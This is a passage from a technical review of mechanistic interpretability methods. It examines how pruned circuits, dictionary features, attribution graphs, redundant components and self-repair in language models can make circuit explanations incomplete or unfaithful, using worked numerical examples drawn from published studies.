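There is a reasonable reply to much of this. A researcher who wants to know how a model closes strings in a certain kind of prompt doesn't need to know what the same neurons do in a poem. In the toy example, it is true that C signals "while" lines in code without dictionaries, and it is true of the full model as well as the circuit. The statement becomes false only when someone drops the condition. Gao and colleagues word their claims in this way. They are confident that their mechanism reflects how the model closes strings "on our task distribution", and reasonably confident of the same for brackets. (The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* disputes whether such circuits capture the model's full computation even there.)

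This reply is correct in that a label restricted to the task distribution is a legitimate finding, and often the only one the evidence supports. But the restriction matters when someone uses the label. An engineer who switched off C to stop the model from writing "while" loops correctly would also make it worse at writing dictionaries. A monitor that reported a "while" loop whenever C was active would be wrong four times out of five on ordinary code. Li and Subramani raise the same concern about methods that edit a model's factual knowledge by changing particular weight matrices, since other behaviours may depend on those matrices.

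Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a frontier model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as ones involving deception or refusal, and using it to support an argument that the frontier model is safe. A node labelled "deception" based on those inputs might also respond to fiction, or might miss forms of deception that the inputs didn't include. The safety argument would depend on the label being accurate for whatever inputs the model receives in use, and the pruning objective doesn't test that.

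## Dictionary features as nodes: duplicates, splits and unexplained remainders

If neurons mix concepts, a circuit can use dictionary features as its nodes instead. A sparse dictionary is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many more features, with only a few active at a time. A circuit of these features would satisfy the first premise if each feature stood for one concept. Dictionary features are generally easier to label than neurons, but their labels can be wrong in new ways, and part of the model's computation ends up in nodes that have no label.

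### How a dictionary supplies features

A sparse dictionary reads a vector h of activations from one place in the model and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, which the function f keeps from going negative. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines what turns it on, and its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what it contributes to the output ĥ when it is on. The vector z often has at least 32 times as many entries as h, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for finding circuits of this kind. Training usually minimises the error in ĥ plus a penalty on active features.

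In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), ĥ is a reconstruction of h itself. A transcoder instead reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it can take the MLP's place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this matters for circuits. Between an SAE feature before an MLP and one after it lies the whole MLP, whose response changes with the input, so a connection measured on one prompt may not hold on the next. Between two transcoder features at the same token position, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is

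z_i × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j).

The dot product comes from the weights alone and is the same for every prompt. Only z_i varies.

Dunefsky and colleagues also inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one model without knowing which was which. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. They judged each feature by the texts that activated it most, so they could have missed a second meaning that appears only at weaker activations.

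In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features each read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. About 88 features were active per token in the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, and about 235 in the largest for Haiku. When the largest dictionary replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence.

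### From a prompt to a graph

A substitute that matches the model's output half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They add a constant equal to whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. This version then gives exactly the model's output on that prompt.

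Freezing these parts also makes every direct interaction between features linear, so the researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the token embeddings, the possible output tokens, and error nodes. An error node holds the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't explain, so it feeds later nodes but has no inputs of its own. The weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation multiplied by its linear effect on the target. The weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold is applied.

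The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the first letter of each word, and then through a feature that promotes "DAG".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

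B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up all paths between each pair of nodes, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. A node's influence score is its entry in B for the output token, or a weighted average if there are several likely outputs.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total strength of paths to the output that comes from paths starting at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Suppose an output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature F and 0.2 from an error node, and F gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The output has weight 1 and F has weight 0.8, so completeness is (1 × 0.8 +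 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67. The only path from the token has strength 0.5 × 0.8, so the replacement score is 0.4.

The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% after two steps and 33% after five. In one published example, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph of the same prompt from separate transcoders for each layer, which generally give longer paths, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

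Wang and colleagues defined completeness differently, requiring a circuit and its model to respond similarly when the same components are disabled. Neither graph score involves disabling components. Neither depends on the feature labels either, so a graph could score 1 on both with every feature mislabelled.

### Pruning by influence

Ameisen and colleagues prune an attribution graph using its edge weights, without testing replacement activations. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges that make up about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

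Pruned nodes count as errors, so completeness falls as the graph shrinks. For another acronym prompt, the published graphs had these sizes:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers chose the default by hand to make the graph readable, and they call the choice arbitrary. To check the ranking, they ablated every feature on 20 prompts. A feature's influence predicted how much ablating it changed the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. But because the method takes absolute values, a feature that works against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

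### Repeats, splits and holes

A feature can have a high influence score without adding anything new. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features. One likely reason is that the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying a signal for later layers to read it.

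Pruning by influence favours such chains. For example, a graph might contain six copies of a feature, each the only input to the next. The last copy supplies 60% of the output's input, and an unrelated feature G supplies the other 40%. Every copy scores 0.6, since all of that influence passes through it, and G scores 0.4. Ignoring the tokens, the total is 4.0 and the 80% cut-off is 3.2, so pruning keeps five of the copies, with a total of 3.0, and drops G. In a real graph the copies may also feed the output directly, which lowers the scores of the later ones and weakens the effect.

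Cross-layer transcoders merge most of these repeats. On the Copenhagen prompt, all the copies became features in the first layer, and the average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3. But the per-layer graph also had Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, so if the model really works that way, the graph is wrong about the mechanism.

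The opposite problem is feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and larger dictionaries had narrower features. A label such as "say 'during'" is therefore too broad for any one of these nodes, and circuits from two prompts may share none of them. Splitting may partly explain why Li and Subramani found so little reuse of dictionary features across prompts.

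In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that a model represents "U.S. city" and "New York" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1. If a dictionary uses one feature for each, both must be active on "New York", and a penalty on the sum of activations is 2. If the New York feature's decoder vector, also of length 1, points midway between the two directions instead, that feature gives the same reconstruction with the general feature off, and the penalty falls to 1.41.

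A researcher who checked the general feature against the texts that activate it would see only U.S. cities and think the label was correct, because the exceptions appear only in texts where the feature should be active and isn't. In a graph for a prompt about New York, the city feature would be missing, which could suggest that the model didn't use the fact that New York is a city. Barez and colleagues also list features that change with the random seed of the training run among the failure modes of SAEs, so retraining a dictionary may change which cities each feature covers.

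Labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 possible sums, which fully describes the feature on that task. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels the researchers had based on text examples. For instance, they had labelled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which is a different step of the calculation. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects such as refusal, where no such plot is possible.

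### Merging features under one label

To make graphs readable, Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In the acronym prompt, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The published diagram shows them as one box because all three feed the same later nodes and the acronym depends only on the word starting with D.

An invented version with numbers shows what such a box can hide.

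| Feature | Active on | Edge to "say D" | Edge to "electronics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | "Digital" in names of organisations | +3 | −1 |
| Y | "digital" anywhere | +2 | 0 |
| Z | "digital" before a noun | +1 | +1 |

All three features are active on the acronym prompt. Merging them and adding up their edges gives one node with an edge of +6 to "say D" and none to "electronics", because −1 and +1 cancel. This reduces the graph from three source nodes and five edges to one node and one edge. On a prompt that mentions "a digital watch", X is off. If Y and Z are as active as before, the merged node keeps its label but has edges of +3 to "say D" and +1 to "electronics". A reader could mistake this change in which features are active for a change in how the model uses the concept.

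Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a group to affect later nodes in the same direction, which would exclude this example. But they found no automatic method for making all the groups they needed, and they leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible. In a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They say they included it because it shares the relevant meaning on this prompt. The simplified diagram does not show that the group contains a polysemantic feature.

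Interventions may not reveal such differences, because the researchers usually change a whole group of features at once. They also left the simplified diagrams out of their sufficiency measurements, since these often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that identify the prompt as a maths problem.

### What falls outside the graph

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes attribution graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps. In the largest dictionaries, the reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are averages, and the error can be far higher on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled capitals and spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered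 the refusal.

Attention patterns are also missing, because the graph takes them as given. It can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces the prediction back to the earlier "Sally". Simpler models solve such prompts with attention heads that find the token that followed "Aunt" last time, but the graph doesn't show whether Haiku does the same. In a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further manual work found three features that respond to the correct option, and interventions showed that they were crucial.

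The completeness and replacement scores don't reflect this gap. Frozen attention patterns aren't nodes, so a graph could have no error nodes and still leave out the decisive step.

A standard graph also leaves out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answers a question may require showing what kept the "unable to answer" features off.

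### Connections that do nothing useful

The dot products between transcoder features, known as virtual weights, don't depend on the prompt, but superposition makes it hard to read a global circuit directly from them. Far more features than dimensions share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour are called interference weights.

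Virtual weights between unrelated features can be large. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many led to features with no clear relation to games. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. They then multiplied each virtual weight V_ij by E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j], where a_i and a_j are the activations of the source and target features and E is the average over the data. This made the lists easier to interpret. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the correction sets a real connection to zero.

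Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer transformer small enough that they could test individual weights. It has 2.9 million parameters, which expand to about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits. They estimated each virtual weight's effectiveness, which is how far removing it would shift the output probabilities. For samples of these weights, they also measured helpfulness, which is the average rise in the model's loss when they removed the weight and is negative for harmful weights.

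Their clearest example involves the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which "E" follows the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, because other paths cancel it out. The example involves only tokens and logits, so a badly trained dictionary can't be the cause.

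Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size alone is a poor guide to which connections matter. Effectiveness was a better guide, since removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Filtering did not produce a readable circuit, however. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Counting only those whose benefit was statistically clear would still leave tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. Settling for 90% of the total helpfulness would reduce this to about 8 million, or 2.4% of the weights, if one ignores how removals affect each other. That is still more than twice the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues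 conclude that a better set of features is a more promising goal than a better filter. The weight-sparse training of Gao and colleagues avoids interference weights, as the forum note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out, but it requires a lot of computation.

### The case for keeping neurons

Dictionaries also take compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* questions whether this training is necessary, and argues that neurons have looked worse than SAE features because of two choices in earlier comparisons.

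One was the choice of nodes. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. On a test in which Llama 3.1 8B must make a verb agree with its subject, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. The other was the attribution method. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With relevance patching, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results. Keeping only those neurons preserved the preference for the right verb form, and ablating only those neurons removed it. (The paper calls the share of the preference that remains after this ablation completeness, so here 0 is the best score.)

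The researchers then traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups Anthropic had found with dictionary features in a different model. Changing the activations of five groups altered the top answer as expected, but changing the "state" group did not. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

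This is good evidence that neuron circuits can be small and causally important, at least on these tasks, but weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. The account covers 23 neurons selected for their descriptions and omits 234 others. Some of the 23 fit their groups loosely. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". Merging neurons under one label hides these differences, as merging dictionary features does.

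Ameisen and colleagues compared labels for transcoder features and neurons, and both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on two measures of interpretability scored by a language model. However, they had set every neuron whose activation fell below a chosen threshold to zero, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* objects that they never ran their gradient-based tracing on ordinary neurons. That comparison would show how much of an attribution graph's clarity comes from the dictionary and how much from the tracing method.

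Using neurons as nodes removes one of the gaps, because neurons are the model's own units. They leave no reconstruction error, so the circuit needs no error nodes. The gap left by attention remains, because relevance patching also holds the attention patterns fixed when it assigns credit. A neuron graph of the "Aunt Sally" prompt would still not explain why the model attended to the earlier "Sally".

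## Redundant parts: which ones pruning drops and which it keeps

Even if every kept node had an accurate label, the second premise, that the parts pruning removed did not contribute to the behaviour, could still be false. This happens most simply when the model has two parts that do the same job. Pruning can then remove one without affecting the behaviour, although both contributed to it in the full model. Pruning doesn't remove every duplicate, and which ones it removes depends on how later nodes combine the copies' signals.

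### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues define an ADDER gate in addition to the AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and the OR gate, which needs only one. In an ADDER gate, the receiving node sums the signals from its senders, so each sender contributes separately.

They build the gates in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads. For the first two gates, each head outputs 1, and an activation function m takes the sum x of the two outputs:

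AND: m(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

OR: m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

With both heads intact, x is 2 and the AND and OR gates both return 1. If one head is set to zero, x is 1, so the AND gate returns 0 and the OR gate still returns 1. For the ADDER gate, one head outputs 1.5 instead of 1, and m(x) = ReLU(x). B is then 2.5 with both heads and 1 or 1.5 with only one.

Their main example joins all three gates:

C = (A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4)

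Call the AND gate B1 and the OR gate B2, and suppose that all four senders are active on every task prompt. Setting some of them to zero has these effects:

| Ablated | B1 | B2 | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A1 or A2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A3 alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A4 alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A3 and A4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A1, A2 and A3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A1, A3 and A4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping either A3 or A4 alone changes nothing, so a search that penalises size will drop one of them. It can't drop both, and it can't drop A1 or A2. The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains A1, A2, the gates, and either A3 or A4.

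Suppose the search keeps A3. Ablating A1, A2 and A3 in the full model lowers the output to 1 rather than 0, because A4 still turns on B2. This ablation reveals the missing copy only if it leaves B2 intact. Wang and colleagues' stricter completeness test reveals it either way, because without A3, the circuit outputs 1 and the model outputs 2.

The missing copy also matters on new inputs. For example, B2 might help a model predict a question mark, while A3 responds to question words such as "what" and A4 to inverted word order such as "did you". If every task prompt resembles "What did you see", both senders are always active, and a circuit with only A3 matches the model. On "Did you see it", only A4 is active, so the model predicts a question mark and the circuit doesn't. A researcher who relied on the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model needs a question word to predict a question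 mark.

Breaking a circuit down into these gates is an idealisation, although Chen and colleagues say it can be done for any circuit. A node that adds its inputs up to a ceiling of 1.5 is partly an OR gate and partly an ADDER. If it has two inputs of 1, removing either one lowers its output by a third. Many real duplicates are probably mixed in this way.

### What each search recovers

According to Chen and colleagues, only noising fully recovers AND gates, and only denoising fully recovers OR gates. Both methods recover ADDER gates, because each sender's effect is visible whether or not the others are present.

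Noising methods differ in how much of an OR gate they miss. Greedy search finds one sender, because the second becomes necessary once the search has deleted the first. A learned mask also keeps one. Which sender survives depends on the search order in greedy search and on the initial values in a learned mask. Plain attribution patching finds neither, because the OR function is flat at x = 2, so its gradient is zero and both senders get a score of zero.

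Integrated gradients could avoid this. If both senders move together from their corrupted to their clean values, x goes from 0 to 2 and the average gradient is one half, so each sender gets half the credit. A circuit found with EAP-IG may therefore contain both copies.

According to the second corollary, the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains all the edges of every AND and ADDER gate and any one edge of each OR gate. Completeness here means that the model's performance collapses when researchers remove the circuit. The smallest circuit with the best completeness contains all the edges of every OR and ADDER gate and any one edge of each AND gate. In the toy example, removing A3, A4 and either A1 or A2 is enough to bring the output to zero.

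Chen and colleagues combine the two kinds of intervention by minimising the sum of two divergences between the circuit and the model, one measured in the clean run and the other in the corrupted run. In greedy search, the damage from deleting an edge is then the sum of the damage in both runs. For learned masks, they train a separate mask for each run and average the results, because training on both objectives together can make the gradients interfere.

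They tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: identifying indirect objects, predicting years, and matching a pronoun to its subject ("Many girls insulted themselves"). They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the circuits found by the combined method damaged performance noticeably more than removing those found by noising alone. The gap was largest for attribution patching, which is consistent with the prediction that this method misses OR gates entirely.

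The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues found 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For learned masks with 5,000 edges on the indirect-object task, pairs of noising circuits differed on about 510 more edges than pairs of combined circuits. The gap was 127 edges for greedy search and about 15 for attribution patching. One would expect this if noising methods choose arbitrarily between duplicates. For learned masks, though, averaging two separately trained masks could reduce random variation even without any OR gates.

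Running both interventions also lets the researchers sort edges by gate type. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDERs. The sorting is reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size; otherwise, many ADDER edges end up in the wrong group. To check the sorting, the researchers removed one or two edges leading to the same receiver. Removing a second edge made little difference for AND gates and much more for ADDERs, while removing a single OR edge had little effect.

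Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits are no more faithful overall than the noising circuits, which makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. Their second corollary predicts this, since including a second sender in an OR gate does not make a circuit more faithful.

### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

The best-known duplicates are in the indirect-object circuit, which must output "Mary" when "John" is the repeated name. Wang and colleagues describe its algorithm as finding the names, discarding the repeated one, and outputting the other. Duplicate token heads signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the attention that name mover heads give to "John". The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

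The circuit has redundancy even in its early steps. Induction heads also detect that "John" is repeated, using information from previous token heads about which word followed the first "John". When Chen and colleagues sorted the edges of the indirect-object circuit, nearly every OR gate connected several heads of the same type to one receiver, such as several induction heads to one S-inhibition head. The AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head whose signals an induction head needed together.

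Wang and colleagues found the name movers with path patching, which replaces what a head sends only along chosen paths. They chose the paths that reach the logits without passing through another attention head. Three heads had a large positive effect on the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each one would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

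Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which normally do little to move the name to the output, had taken over. The researchers called them backup name mover heads and included them in the circuit.

Compensation of this kind can make an important node look dispensable. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and that ablating it makes later heads add 1.9 more than usual. The measured effect of the ablation is

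2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1.

If a search deletes any node with an effect below 0.2, it deletes this head. The later heads then supply the answer, so ablating them would have an effect of nearly 2.0, and the search keeps them. The final circuit can be faithful even though these backups have replaced the head that mainly supplies the answer in the full model.

Searching over edges makes this less likely. If the search cuts only the edge from a name mover to the logits, later heads still receive the name mover's usual signal, so the backups do not respond and the measured effect is close to the full 2.0. The backups respond only when the search also changes the signals that reach them. Path patching worked for the same reason.

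### Self-repair in later studies

Researchers now call this compensation self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises the earlier findings. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B compensated for one another, and called this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to small numbers of neurons in late layers. They concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

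Normalisation can compensate for an ablated head even when no other node acts as a backup. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. If ablating a head reduces that size from 5 to 4, every remaining contribution to the output becomes 25% larger. Those that favoured the right answer now favour it more strongly.

The neurons that Rushing and Nanda identified counteract an earlier head. Ablating that head reduces this effect, which makes up for part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues had found a similar process, copy suppression, in a head of GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. If ablating a name mover makes "Mary" a weaker prediction, this head suppresses "Mary" less.

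Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general comes from such opposition, which exists before any ablation. They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements are true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in only one fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference between the two verdicts.

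Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it gradually. Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ the partner's activation minus the original's. They set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ.

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = 0 it doesn't distinguish between the statements, and at λ = −1 it has its activation on the partner statement. For each later unit, they then measured how much it contributed to the right verdict at each value of λ. Between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

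E(λ) = own + γλ.

The coefficient γ is negative for counterweights, the researchers' name for units that oppose the core. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, for example, a unit contributes −1 in normal operation and +0.5 when the core's signal is gone. Someone running an ablation study would measure a rise of 1.5 and might describe the unit as a backup that had switched on. But if a unit switched on only after the signal fell below some level, its contribution would follow a bent line as the signal weakened. The straight lines, fitted at three values of λ, predicted contributions at values in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

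Of 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers had selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for other units. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may work by a different mechanism, and the evidence from larger models comes from a single task.

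If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the second premise is weaker than the word "backup" suggests. An account of normal operation can reasonably leave out a spare part that is idle at those times, but a counterweight affects the output on every prompt, so a circuit without it omits a working part.

Their analysis also explains why the amount of self-repair depends on the ablation method. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Mean ablation sets it to about 2 (λ = 0), while zero ablation sets it well below its value on the false statement (λ = −2). Zero ablation therefore adds a strong signal for the wrong answer as well as removing the signal for the right one. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their experiments, but this doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's finding, because swapping an activation need not shrink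 the residual stream as deleting a head can.

Parts of a network also seem to commonly oppose each other in normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. The pattern developed during pretraining. It was absent from GPT-2, so it can't account for the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit.

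*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) provides evidence that released suppression and backup heads both help compensate for removed heads. Its experiments removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another from Pythia-410M. The backup response grew as more heads were removed, while copy suppression fell and had almost disappeared by the tenth. Once no suppression is left, its release can't compensate for further removals. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the backups may depend on changes that reach them through other parts of the model.

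### Duplicates that add up

Pruning usually keeps duplicates whose signals are added together. The three name movers do the same job, but Chen and colleagues found that the output combines them as an ADDER. Removing one therefore lowers the score by the amount it contributed, unless later nodes compensate. Across their tasks, ADDER gates contributed more to the output than either AND or OR gates.

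Even when pruning has made a circuit as small as it can, the circuit can still contain a lot of repetition, as Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit shows. A head in layer 2 averages the open brackets and writes the result to channel 1249 of the residual stream. Layer 3 writes a closely correlated signal to the same channel. One of its heads performs essentially the same calculation as layer 2, and another copies layer 2's result. The layer 4 head that compares the channel with a threshold therefore reads the sum of both signals.

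An invented example shows why the search can't drop the second copy. Suppose layer 2 writes 2 for nested lists and 1 for flat ones, and layer 3 adds half as much again. The totals are 3 and 1.5, and a threshold of 2.2 separates them. Without layer 3 the values are 2 and 1, both below the threshold, so the circuit treats every list as flat. Multiplying layer 2's signal by 1.5 would fix this, but the pruning algorithm can only keep a node's activation or replace it with a fixed mean, so it has to keep both copies.

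Gao and colleagues tested whether layer 3 adds anything new to the channel by replacing its contribution with a linear function of layer 2's and measuring the loss on general code. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), less than a fifth of the 0.004-nat rise when they set the contribution to zero. Layer 2's signal can therefore largely replace layer 3's, and the researchers call layer 3 redundant on this channel.

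They found a second case at the end of the circuit. Channel 1079 signals that a nested list needs closing, and the final MLP uses it to compute the logits. Removing this MLP harms the circuit, but rescaling channel 1079 makes up for it. On general code, replacing the MLP's output with a linear function raised the loss by 0.000058 nats, compared with 0.000269 nats for setting the output to zero.

The researchers simplified their description by removing the redundant parts and rescaling the remaining signals. This left out 59 nodes, most of those that survived pruning, which the researchers considered unnecessary for explaining the algorithm. Even a small circuit can therefore be several times larger than the mechanism it contains.

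Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling one node to stand for several can hide superposition. Suppose two nodes have the activations

P = d + e and Q = d − e,

where d is nesting depth and e is some unrelated concept that is always zero on the task. On task prompts P and Q are identical, so 2P can replace P + Q without any error. On other text, the sum P + Q is still 2d, but 2P is 2d + 2e. The two nodes together represented two concepts, and merging them would make them look like two copies of one.

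Gao and colleagues' measurement of the loss on general code therefore matters, because e would vary there. Their result is good evidence that most of layer 3's contribution to the channel repeats layer 2's, but weaker evidence that the contribution does nothing else. This is because the replacement still caused about a sixth of the damage of zeroing, and an average over all tokens can hide an effect on rare ones.

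### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours may have no backup that is easy to find. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models predict whether a person or a thing comes next. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" is likely to be followed by a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a thing, such as a storm. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. In each model, they took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

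They then removed the whole circuit from the graph and ran the same search on what was left. In a separate test, they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges. The table gives the faithfulness of the best circuit from each new search. A faithfulness of 1 would match the full model.

| Model | Original circuit | After removing the whole circuit | After removing the top 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
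| GPT-2 small | 0.862 | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.921 | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.879 | 0.0001 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

None of the new circuits came close to performing the task. In the indirect-object circuit, by contrast, the model lost only 5% of its score without its three main heads.

The removed circuits were large, however, with between about 3,200 and 42,000 edges of the underlying graph. They may therefore have already included any backup, especially since EAP-IG can assign importance to both inputs of an OR gate. Removing only 20 edges makes this less likely, but the test could still miss a backup. One of the highest-scoring edges runs from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. If several later routes depend on that MLP, cutting its input disables them all, and the test would find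 no backup even if those routes duplicated one another.

Punzo and colleagues limit their conclusion to compact backups that the same search could find. They note that a backup might appear only with a different objective or on different data, or might be spread over a much larger set of edges.

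## Computation spread over many small contributions

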